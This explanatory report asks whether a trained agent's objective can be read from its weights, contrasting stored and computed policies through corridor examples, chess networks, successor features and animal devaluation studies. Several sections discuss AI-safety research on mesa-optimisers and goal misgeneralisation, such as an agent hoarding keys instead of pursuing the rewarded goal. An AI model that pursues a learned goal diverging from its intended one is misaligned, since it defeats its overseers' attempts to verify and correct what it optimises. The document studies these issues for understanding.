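# Stored Policies and Computed Policies: Whether a Trained Agent's Objective Can Be Read from Its Weights

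## What is the difference between a stored policy and one computed from an objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to act in an *environment*, such as a board game, a maze or a simulated room. At each step the agent observes the situation and takes an action, and the environment changes in response. The designers attach a number, the *reward*, to certain events, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in total. The result is a *policy*, the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation.

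An agent with a *computed policy* represents its objective and works out, as it runs, which action will achieve it. An agent with a *stored policy* contains the responses themselves, with no representation of the objective they serve. The two may behave the same way, but the difference matters when researchers examine an agent's internals to find out what its objective is.

### Inside the agent

Many such agents are neural networks, programs that pass their input through layers of simple arithmetic. A network's *parameters*, or *weights*, are numbers learned during training that stay fixed while the agent acts. Its *activations* are numbers it computes anew from each input. For example, a network that navigates mazes uses the same weights in every maze, but its activations change at each step.

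The training reward guides how the weights are adjusted, but the finished network need not contain a copy of it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training ends, the agent's actions no longer depend on that reward.

Reward often arrives late. In chess, it may come only when the game ends. Many agents therefore learn a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a situation, written $V(s)$, or from an action taken in it, written $Q(s,a)$. Some agents also have a *transition model*, which predicts what situation follows from an action. With these, an agent can *plan* by forming possible courses of action, evaluating their predicted consequences and choosing accordingly.

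Model-based methods use a transition model, typically to plan. Model-free methods adjust a policy or value function directly from experience, without a built-in model or planning procedure. These labels describe what the engineers built, not necessarily what a large network has learned to do with its weights.

### Where the preference sits

A stored policy can be as simple as a printed table that pairs chess positions with replies. The person who compiled the table may have wanted to win, but no entry marks checkmate as desirable. A conventional chess engine instead computes its moves from an objective. It generates possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to with an evaluation function, and plays the first move of the best line. A programmer can replace the evaluation function, for example by reversing its sign, so that the same search finds ways to lose.

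A thermostat with a dial shows that a device can have a separable target without planning towards it. The dial setting encodes a temperature, and the switching rule compares the room's temperature with it, so one can locate the target and change it. But the thermostat has no transition model and doesn't compare alternatives. The chess engine, by contrast, has a separable target and plans towards it.

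An agent has an *internal objective* if a separable part of its network encodes which outcomes the agent favours and the rest of the network uses that part to select actions. A computed policy evaluates possible actions or plans against such an objective at runtime, while a stored policy maps situations to actions without one. A stored policy need not be memorised case by case, since it can generalise to situations the network never met in training. Being "in the weights" does not distinguish the two kinds of policy, because a network's fixed weights encode everything it has learned, including any planning procedure.

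### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge drew much the same line in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at an AI-safety company. *Direct optimisation* solves a new problem for each new situation. If $J(s,a)$ scores how well action $a$ serves the objective in situation $s$, and $A$ is the set of available actions, a direct optimiser computes

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A} J(s,a).$$

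Here $\pi$ stands for the policy, and "arg max" for the action with the highest score. The agent may also search over whole plans and carry out the first step of the best one. The post's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible move sequences for each decision. With more computing time, it builds a larger tree.

*Amortised optimisation* learns a map from situation to answer and afterwards only evaluates the map. Let $f_\phi$ be a network with weights $\phi$, let $D$ be a collection of situations paired with good actions, and let $L$ measure how far the network's answer lies from the good one. Then

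$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L(a, f_\phi(s))\big], \qquad \pi(s) = f_{\hat\phi}(s).$$

A stored policy also comes from optimisation, but that optimisation adjusts the weights and finishes before the agent encounters the situation. It is called amortised because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little computation to produce.

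Reinforcement learning seldom has a ready list of good actions. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, covers this by letting the training loss use the objective itself. For a policy that learns from action values, this amounts to

$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q(s, f_\phi(s))\big].$$

The value function $Q$ is used to train $f_{\hat\phi}$ but is not needed to run it. Amos defines amortised models by whether they access the objective when producing an answer. A *fully amortised* model does not, while a *semi-amortised* model does, typically over several rounds of refinement. Amortisation can save a lot of time. In one of the tutorial's examples, an image-modelling task, the amortised network solved a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

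Conjecture's post pairs direct optimisation with model-based reinforcement learning and amortised optimisation with model-free. This pairing is sound as a description of training methods, but one common design is harder to classify. Many model-free agents learn $Q(s,a)$ and then, at runtime, compute an arg max in each situation to find the action with the highest value. The post still counts these agents as amortised, which is reasonable because $Q$ already accounts for what will happen after the action. Someone who extracted $Q$ would learn which actions the agent prefers, but not which outcomes make those actions good.

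### Mesa-optimisers and internally-represented goals

In their work on AI safety, Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. They call it the *base optimiser*, and the criterion it uses the *base objective*. Sometimes the base optimiser produces a network that runs its own search, which they call a *mesa-optimiser* (*mesa* serves as the opposite of *meta*). The objective this search uses is the *mesa-objective*. It is whatever objective training found that led to good performance, not one that someone wrote down, and it may differ from the base objective.

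In this report's terms, a mesa-optimiser is a network with a computed policy, and its mesa-objective is an internal objective. A model that learns the right output for each input separately, like the table of moves, cannot be a mesa-optimiser. Other cases are less clear, and the paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimiser" exists. Its footnotes add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

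*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a looser definition that avoids some of the difficulty. A policy is *planning towards internally-represented goals* if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, a model-based agent with three learned components: one estimates the current state, one predicts the next state from an action, and one predicts the reward in a state. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward, and refines its plans towards those with higher totals. If the reward component has learned to represent desirable outcomes robustly, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals under this definition.

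In PlaNet, one can point to the component that plans. A model-free agent is a single network with no labelled parts, but Ngo and colleagues argue that it could plan implicitly, with outcomes, predictions and plans represented somewhere in its weights and activations. They considered a stricter definition that would require an internal value, reward or utility function, but set it aside because it is hard to specify what would qualify. An agent could meet their looser definition by predicting and favouring outcomes through processes spread throughout the network, so there may be no separate part for a researcher to extract.

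### What behaviour leaves open

Could one not simply watch the agent? If it reaches the goal by varied routes and recovers from setbacks, it seems natural to infer that it represents the goal. Hubinger and colleagues reject the inference, because being an optimiser is a matter of internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and it does so because a human designer optimised it for that; the cap itself searches for nothing. They give the name *behavioural objective* to the objective a system appears to optimise, formally the one that a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Every system has one, if only a trivial one. Take any policy $\pi$ and define

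$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy maximises $R$ perfectly, even if the system is a bottle cap. So we can't infer how an agent selects actions from the fact that it can be described as maximising something.

An agent's mistakes, like its successes, can be consistent with either kind of policy. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described by Ngo and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training. In test levels with more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had enough. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal other than the one training rewarded. Either an internal objective that favours keys or a stored tendency to walk towards any key in view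 would explain the behaviour.

Chess is a harder test, because strong play seems to require calculation. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the winning chances of about 15 billion position-and-move pairs, then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. Their program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without any explicit search. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorised positions cannot explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

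That rules out a literal table, but it does not show what the network does instead. Five years earlier, Hubinger and colleagues had guessed that a plain value-learning network that played chess well would plausibly have to run something like a tree search. The playing results fit that guess, but they fit equally well with a very large body of learned judgements about positions, so we can't tell from any rating which of the two the network uses.

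Evidence for planning therefore has to come from inside the agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They did not accept strong play as proof of planning, or even the fact that their type of agent plays better with extra computing time, because other mechanisms might produce the same behavior.

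### Mixtures

Real systems can combine both kinds of policy. The Go program AlphaGo, one of the hybrids in Conjecture's post, uses learned estimates to choose which moves its search examines and to cut lines short. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, put numbers on the exchange in a much simpler setting. Their procedure stores the solutions to $M$ sample problems. Given a new problem, it retrieves the solution of the nearest stored one and improves it with $K$ steps of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves a candidate answer in the direction that most improves the objective. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, the memory that suffices to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to

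$$\left(\frac{\rho^{K}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions along which the problems vary and $\rho$, a number below 1, reflects how quickly the steps converge. Each extra step at runtime cuts the memory bound by the same factor. At $K=0$ the procedure is pure look-up.

These are convex problems, not neural networks, but the example shows that the amount of runtime computation is distinct from access to the objective. Computation can vary by degree, but a method either uses the objective or doesn't. Even a single refinement step needs the objective's gradient, while pure look-up needs only the old answers.

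Trained networks are less clear-cut. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search, and Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In many tactically complex positions, the network represents future moves in the correct line, and interfering with those representations changes its output. They did not test whether it compares several lines. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found evidence that the network considers alternatives and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although how it does this varies strongly with the position. These results count against a guess in Conjecture's post that powerful internal search would be hard to implement in networks without recurrence, but this look-ahead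 falls well short of a full tree search.

Look-ahead does not necessarily determine the move, even when it is present. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors (tendencies to prefer certain moves) can override it in the same engine's network. The choices of such an agent have no single source. Look-ahead alone also does not show that a network has an internal objective, because the network could represent the next moves of a good line without scoring outcomes anywhere.

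A method that looks for an objective in an agent's weights works only if the weights contain one. Arun Jose's post "Trying to isolate objectives" proposed finding the objective by comparing weights before and after a change of reward, which assumes that the policy is computed from an objective. If the policy were stored, the weights would still differ, because further training changes the weights of any network that has something left to learn. The differences would reflect new stored responses rather than a new objective.

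## How does each kind of policy respond when the reward changes?

Retraining an agent on a new reward can produce the same new behaviour whether its policy is stored or computed, but the two kinds of policy differ in how much must change inside the agent and how soon its behaviour changes. A toy corridor is small enough to show every number. Psychologists have run a version of the same test on rats and people for decades, and their results also show how a stored policy can pass it.

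### A corridor with five squares

The squares are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts on square 2, 3 or 4 and steps left or right until it reaches square 1 or square 5, which ends the episode. Reward A is 1 for reaching square 5 and 0 otherwise. A *discount* of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 on the $k$-th step is worth $0.9^{k-1}$. The designers train the agent on reward A, then switch to reward B, which is 1 for reaching square 1 and 0 otherwise, and train until the agent again acts as well as possible.

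Suppose the agent's policy is a table of preferred moves.

| Square | Move after training on A | Move after retraining on B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | left |
| 3 | right | left |
| 4 | right | left |

All 3 entries change, and a prize of 10 on square 1 would have led to the same three moves.

An agent with a table of action values stores $Q(s,a)$ for each square and step, and takes the step with the higher value.

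| Square | Left, under A | Left, under B | Right, under A | Right, under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

From square 3 under reward A, the agent can reach the prize in two steps by going right, so stepping right has a value of 0.9. Stepping left first adds two steps and lowers the value to 0.729. Retraining changes 4 of the 6 entries. The other two, for stepping right from square 2 and left from square 4, stay at 0.81 because the agent then reaches the prize on its third step whichever end holds it.

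A planner stores a transition model and five reward entries, one for each square. When B replaces A, the entry for square 5 falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for square 1 rises from 0 to 1. The other three entries and the transition model stay the same. On square 4, the planner calculates that a step to the right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while three steps to the left earn 0.81, so it moves left. Changing these two numbers makes the planner act exactly as the two tables do after retraining.

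The gap widens as the corridor gets longer. With 101 squares, the table of moves changes in 99 places and the table of values in 196 of its 198 entries, but still only 2 of the planner's reward entries change.

The planner also needs less experience. It can learn everything that has changed by visiting each end once. If the table-based agent learns in the usual way, by comparing each value with the value of the next square, the same two visits correct only the two entries for steps that lead straight to an end. On square 3 the table still gives 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, so the agent walks away from the new prize until further steps have corrected the entries for the inner squares.

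It is a separate question whether subtracting a neural network's old weights from its new ones would isolate a changed objective, because those weights, unlike the numbers in these agents, have no labels.

### Successor features: a new objective with old predictions

Some agents keep the reward separate, as the planner does, and still depend on a policy they learned earlier. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a design for environments in which the reward changes but the effects of actions do not. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features of each step,

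$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w,$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$, $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ says how much each feature is worth. The value of an action under a policy $\pi$ then splits in the same way:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

The *successor features* $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ give the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ from then on. If the features in the corridor record which square the agent has just reached, then $w$ is the planner's list of five reward entries, and $\psi$ predicts which squares the agent will reach and how soon. When the features mark situations in this way, $\psi$ is essentially Peter Dayan's older *successor representation*.

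When such an agent is trained on reward A, its policy is to go right everywhere. Its reward entries can then be replaced with those for B without retraining.

| Square and step | Predicted squares, with discounts | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, left | 1 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2, right | 3 (1), 4 (0.9), 5 (0.81) | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3, left | 2 (1), 3 (0.9), 4 (0.81), 5 (0.729) | 0.729 | 0 |
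| 3, right | 4 (1), 5 (0.9) | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4, left | 3 (1), 4 (0.9), 5 (0.81) | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4, right | 5 (1) | 1 | 0 |

With the entries for A, the scores match the value table exactly. With the entries for B, the agent turns left only at square 2. At squares 3 and 4, both steps score 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The transition model of the corridor would show a short path to square 1, but the successor features don't contain that path because they describe only what happens if the agent walks right after its first step.

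The scores correctly measure how much of reward B the *old* policy would collect after each first step. Choosing the best-scoring step is always at least as good as following that policy, and here it is better at one square. If the agent now relearns its predictions for the improved policy, still going right where the scores tie, it learns that a step left from square 3 leads to square 2 and then to the prize. Another round of relearning corrects square 4, so the behaviour changes by one square per round even though the new objective takes effect at once.

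Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and choosing

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \tilde Q^{\pi_i}(s,a),$$

where $\tilde Q^{\pi_i}$ is the estimated value of an action under policy $\pi_i$ and the new reward. They prove that if every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the resulting policy falls short of the best stored one by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. In the corridor that is $20\epsilon$. An agent that had also stored features for walking left would handle reward B perfectly from every square. The guarantee compares the agent with its own stored policies, however, and a collection without any leftward policy gives it little to draw on.

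This agent has an internal objective by the definition used so far, because $w$ is separable and the agent uses it at every step. A researcher could find $w$, edit it and still see the agent change course on only one square out of three. The effect is limited because the agent relies on predictions made for another policy, but the researcher could easily conclude that the edited numbers were not the objective.

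### Devaluing the food

Barreto and colleagues suggest thinking of $w$ as an animal's current tastes, since water is worth more to a thirsty animal than to a hungry one. Psychologists change those tastes directly in *outcome devaluation* experiments. An animal learns to work for a food, then the experimenter makes the food unattractive away from the task and tests whether the animal works less for it.

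Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of whether they pressed. They then conditioned one group to avoid the earned food and a control group to avoid the free food. Both groups were tested with the lever in *extinction*, meaning that pressing no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group, both in an experiment that provided the two foods on separate days and in one that alternated them within a session.

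The control group matters because an aversion might make a rat sluggish in general. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The extinction procedure also matters, because a rat that pressed, received the food and disliked it could learn to press less without ever having represented what the lever produced.

We can run the same test in the corridor by setting the reward at square 5 to 0 without letting the agent visit that square. The value table still contains 0.9 for stepping right from square 3, so an agent that uses it keeps going. The planner and the successor-feature agent both lose their preference immediately. The successor-feature agent still predicts that it will reach square 5, but it now multiplies that prediction by a reward of 0. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore evidence that an animal represents the outcome's worth separately, but it does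 not show that the animal plans.

The result also depends on how long the animal has trained. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Psychologists call the sensitive behaviour *goal-directed* and the insensitive behaviour *habitual*. Daw, Niv and Dayan explained the difference with two controllers working in parallel. One searches a tree of possible actions and their consequences. The other stores, or *caches*, a single value for each action, without any information about the kind of food the action leads to.

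Each controller in this model also estimates how uncertain its values are, and the one with lower uncertainty determines the choice. Early in training, the tree search has lower uncertainty because each new experience immediately informs the value of every action. But each step of search adds computational error, while looking up a cached number adds almost none. With enough training on a simple task, the cached value of the lever press therefore becomes more reliable. When the rats had to learn about two actions and two foods, they remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The model reproduces this because the same amount of experience has to cover more cases.

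Brain damage can remove either kind of control. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally and stay sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. The same lever press can thus come from a computed policy in one week and a stored one some weeks later.

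### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal, because it is hard to surprise the same animal twice. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that repeats the test on every trial. Seventeen people each made 201 pairs of choices. They first chose between two options, X and Y. Option X led to one coloured state, $x$, on 70 per cent of trials and to another, $y$, on the rest, and option Y did the reverse. In each state they chose between two further options, which paid money with probabilities that drifted slowly throughout the experiment.

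Trials with a rare transition help distinguish simple reinforcement from planning. Suppose a person chooses X, lands unexpectedly in $y$ and wins. A learner that repeats rewarded actions will become more likely to choose X again. A planner will become more likely to choose Y, because the win makes $y$ look better and Y usually leads there. So researchers look at the *stay probability*, the chance that someone repeats their first choice on the next trial. It should depend only on whether the person won if they learn by simple reinforcement, but if they plan, a win should raise it after a common transition and lower it after a rare one.

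People showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice, and the effect of winning also depended on the kind of transition. Both results were highly statistically significant. When the researchers fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61 per cent for cached values and 39 per cent for planning. They had expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward learning, to follow the cached values alone, but brain scans showed that it reflected both cached and planned values. The planned values contributed more to this activity in people whose choices relied more on planning.

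### Changing the rewards or changing the paths

An agent with a successor representation would pass the devaluation test and can also produce the planner's pattern in the two-step task. A test that distinguishes this agent from a planner must change something other than the value of an outcome the agent already predicts.

In one experiment, 58 people played games in which they watched sequences of pictures. The pictures formed two paths, each with a beginning, a middle and an end, and one end gave a larger reward. Once the participants had learned which path was better, they saw only the middles and ends, with one of two changes. In some games the two ends had swapped rewards (*reward revaluation*). In others the ends kept their rewards but the middles now led to the opposite ends (*transition revaluation*). Either change reverses which beginning is better. The participants then said which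 beginning they preferred, although they had not seen either one since the change.

Cached values for the starting states would be out of date whether the reward at the end or the path to it had changed. A planner would handle both changes equally well, since it can combine the old first step with whatever it has just learned. A successor representation of a starting state already predicts its old end state, so it responds correctly when the reward there changes. It responds incorrectly when the path changes, because it stored the whole path as one prediction and has had no chance to relearn it.

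Each participant played eight games with swapped rewards, eight with swapped paths and four with no change. Participants revised their preferences more after a reward change than after a path change. But they revised them far more after a path change than after no change, which a successor representation alone cannot explain. They also answered more slowly in the games with swapped paths. A mixture of a successor representation and planning fitted the results.

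A simpler explanation would be that people plan but learn about rewards faster than about paths. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. A second experiment on revaluation tested this explanation by adding *policy revaluation*. It had 115 recruits, of whom 27 failed to learn the task. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and a large new reward appeared in a room that they could reach but had learned not to choose. Because only a reward had changed, a planner that learns quickly about rewards should have adapted. A successor representation should have failed because its predictions from the first room followed the old choices, which is the same problem the corridor agent had at square 3.

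After policy revaluation, participants changed their first move less often than after ordinary reward revaluation and about as often as after transition revaluation, which counts against the simpler explanation. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write that there is substantial evidence that people and animals use successor representations, although how they acquire them remains unsettled.

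### Habits that look like plans

Some artificial agents produce the planner's pattern on the two-step task without planning, a weakness of the task that matters for trained networks. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) found this by simulating several agents in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*

Akam and colleagues found that in the original task, an optimised planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple cached-value learner on 55.8 per cent, so planning brought no advantage. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reaches the same conclusion from its own simulations. Researchers who want to use the task with animals therefore need a version in which planning wins more often. Akam and colleagues tried one with common transitions on 80 per cent of trials, a single action in each second-step state, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped between the states every 50 trials.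 In this version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the cached-value learner on 59.4 per cent.

But in the new version, the cached-value learner also appeared to plan. Its stay probability depended on transitions even though its learning rule ignored them. This dependence came from the agent's preferences before each trial. An agent with a strong preference usually prefers the correct option, which produces more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. Those two types of trial therefore tend to start with a strong preference, which leads the agent to repeat its choice whatever the outcome. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the false signal.

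Two other agents passed even the corrected analysis. One used the previous trial as a cue. After a win in $x$ or a loss in $y$ it chose X, and after a win in $y$ or a loss in $x$ it chose Y. Once it has learned these rules, it does not need to revise any value when the rewards swap, because the rules hold whichever state is rewarded. An analysis that looks further back can distinguish this agent from a planner, because only the last trial affects the agent's choice, whereas a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials.

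The more sophisticated agent kept a running estimate of the probability that each of the two states was currently the good one, which was hidden from it. It updated this estimate after every win or loss using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, and allowed for an occasional swap. It then followed a fixed rule of choosing X if $x$ was probably good and Y if $y$ was. Although it never predicted where an action would lead, it earned about as much as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but experiments on animals and people seldom produce that much data.

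An agent of this kind has a stored policy with a memory. Akam and colleagues describe its estimate of the hidden state as a form of world model, and they see the distinction between model-based and model-free learning as closer to a spectrum than a strict division. Still, no part of the agent evaluates the consequences of X and Y. It can respond to a change of reward because that change happened often enough during training for the right response to become a habit.

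The corridor could produce the same illusion. Suppose we train an agent that remembers where it last found the prize, using long runs of episodes in which the prize sits at one end and then moves to the other. The agent would only need to learn the rule "walk towards the end where the prize was last found". After one success at the new end, it would reverse its moves on all three squares, faster than the value table and more completely than the successor-feature agent, even though it contains no transition model or reward entry.

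Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain the original human results, because those participants knew how the task worked and completed only about 200 trials. Heavily trained animals are more likely to acquire them. One remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time as well, so that X sometimes leads mostly to $y$. Then a win in $x$ is no longer enough to determine which option to choose, and a fixed rule must use both the rewards and the current transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design for that reason. Learning the current transitions and planning with them is still straightforward, but the habits needed to imitate this planning become much more complicated.

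### A network trained without a model

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports an experiment with a *recurrent* network, which carries activations forward from each step to the next and so has a memory. The network received its previous reward as part of its input, and a model-free method trained it on many short versions of a two-step task. Common transitions had probability 0.75. One second-step state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which state was better varied at random between episodes.

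After training, the network showed the planner's pattern of stay probabilities. When the experimenters withheld the reward from its input, it performed at chance. Wang and colleagues later proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists model-based behaviour in the two-step task among the findings their model explains.

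The result shows that a model-free training method can produce a network that behaves as a planner would in this task. It can't show that the network plans, because the transition probabilities stayed the same in every episode and only the location of the reward moved. Under those conditions, the agent that tracks a hidden state succeeds with a fixed rule. The 2016 paper cites the work of Akam and colleagues and acknowledges that its pattern has other interpretations.

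These networks can also adapt to a change in reward without a change in their weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) explains that slow training shapes the weights so that the activations alone can then adapt the network to a new task of the same kind. In another experiment from the 2016 paper, a network chose among eleven options for five steps. One option, different in each episode, gave a reward of 5, and nine gave 1. The last gave at most 1, but the exact amount indicated which option gave 5. The network learned to try this informative option once, giving up a little reward, and then to take the best option for the rest of the episode. It stored the location of the best option in its activations, and comparing its weights before and after that discovery would have shown no difference.

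The network's learned strategy was fitted to the reward changes it had practised. In simpler choices between two options, some networks were trained on problems where the two options' chances of giving a reward always summed to 1, so a result from either gave information about both. These networks did well on new problems of that type, but when the two chances were independent, they did worse than networks trained on independent chances. The agent that had learned to walk towards the end of the corridor where it last found the prize would face a similar difficulty if the prize appeared on square 3, because it has no rule for that square, whereas a planner would need to change only its reward entries.

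## When does training favour storing a policy, and when computing it?

Training does not necessarily produce a planner, even though a planner handles changes that were absent from training better than a stored policy does. Training keeps whatever weights earn reward in the situations the agent meets during training. Whether those weights contain a planner depends on the task, the network's design and the training method. Hubinger and colleagues set out conditions that should favour a mesa-optimiser, an agent that runs its own search. They argued from theory because, in 2019, they expected such agents to appear mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed. Experiments with board games and simulated robots can now partly test their argument.

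### Optimising once or every time

Finding a good policy takes optimisation, which Hubinger and colleagues measure in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can do this optimisation by tuning the agent's responses, or the agent can do it by searching when it acts.

Suppose an environment contains $N$ situations, each of which requires a completely different policy, and training has $P$ bits to spend. Building an agent that contributes $x$ bits of its own search in every situation costs $f(x)$ bits. The rest goes into tuning, spread over all $N$ situations, so the best amount of search is

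$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

Each additional bit of search takes away $f'(x)/N$ bits of tuning per situation, so adding it is worthwhile as long as $f'(x)$ is smaller than $N$. If each bit of search takes 50 bits of training, an agent with 10 situations loses 5 bits of tuning in each to gain 1 bit of search, so training favours storing the policy. With 1,000 situations, the agent loses only 0.05 bits in each, so training favours computing it.

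This model fits the extreme cases. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while chess games constantly reach new positions, and the strongest chess programs search through possible moves. Most tasks lie between these two. Situations usually have something in common, so tuning for one helps with others, and the effective $N$ is smaller than it looks. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

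### Counting entries in a maze

Training methods also tend to favour simpler solutions, and a planner can be a compact way to encode a complicated policy. Suppose a maze has 64 squares, the agent can try four moves from each, and any square may be the goal. A table of moves needs one entry for each pair of position and goal, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. A planner receives the goal at runtime and stores where each move leads, which takes 64 × 4 = 256 entries.

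| | Any square can be the goal | The goal never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | 4,096 entries | 64 entries |
| Planner | 256 entries, plus 64 supplied at runtime | 256 entries, plus 64 for the stored goal |

Each extra goal adds 64 entries to the table, so by the fifth goal the table has more entries than the planner's list of transitions. Each table entry takes 2 bits to pick one of four moves, while each transition takes 6 bits to pick one of 64 destinations. Even so, the table for all 64 goals needs 8,192 bits and the transitions only 1,536. The planner also needs a search procedure, but the same procedure works for a maze of any size.

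With one fixed goal, computing the policy saves no space, because a stored table of actions is smaller. Designers often train agents this way, on a single reward that never changes.

Search saves space again when the maze changes. An 8-by-8 grid has 112 places for an inner wall, so it has $2^{112}$ possible layouts (about $5 \times 10^{33}$), too many for any table to cover. An agent that sees the walls can apply one search procedure to every layout without storing the transitions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a general maze-solver from training on just one long maze, because listing every turn takes more space than describing how to search.

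But training on changing mazes favours a planner without favouring a goal that someone could replace. If the agent always has to find the exit, that goal can be built into its search procedure. Training favours keeping the goal separate from the search only when the goal varies too.

The count also overstates the planner's advantage, because a stored policy does not have to be a table. In an open room without walls, the rule "step towards the goal" gives a correct move from every square to any other and needs no transition model. Compression favours planning only where no such simple rule performs nearly as well.

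### Simple programs and simple networks

Several features of training favour compact policies. Designers may penalise large weights or make parts of a network share weights, and a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently. Networks also tend to fit simple functions even without such measures.

A short program can still require a complex network. Search takes few lines of code because a loop can repeat the same instructions hundreds of times. A feed-forward network has no loops because it passes its input through each layer once. Unless its layers share weights, each layer that performs a search step needs its own copy of that step. Hubinger and colleagues thought a method that looked for the shortest source code would plausibly find an optimiser, but were less sure about realistic training methods.

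Training must also be able to reach the planner through small improvements. Each correct entry in a table of moves helps immediately in one situation, but a transition model improves performance only once the network also has a procedure for searching it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected that a large part of the planning algorithm might have to be present before performance improved.

### The cost of planning at runtime

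A table supplies a move in one step. A planner that works outwards from the goal, one square per round, needs up to 63 rounds if the maze is a single winding corridor. A network with 15 layers and one round per layer would find the way only from squares within 15 steps of the goal. It could cover the whole maze in 6 rounds by doubling the length of the known paths each time, but it would then have to keep track of all 4,096 pairs of squares in its activations, which would temporarily bring back the large table.

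A penalty on running time favours stored policies. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser.

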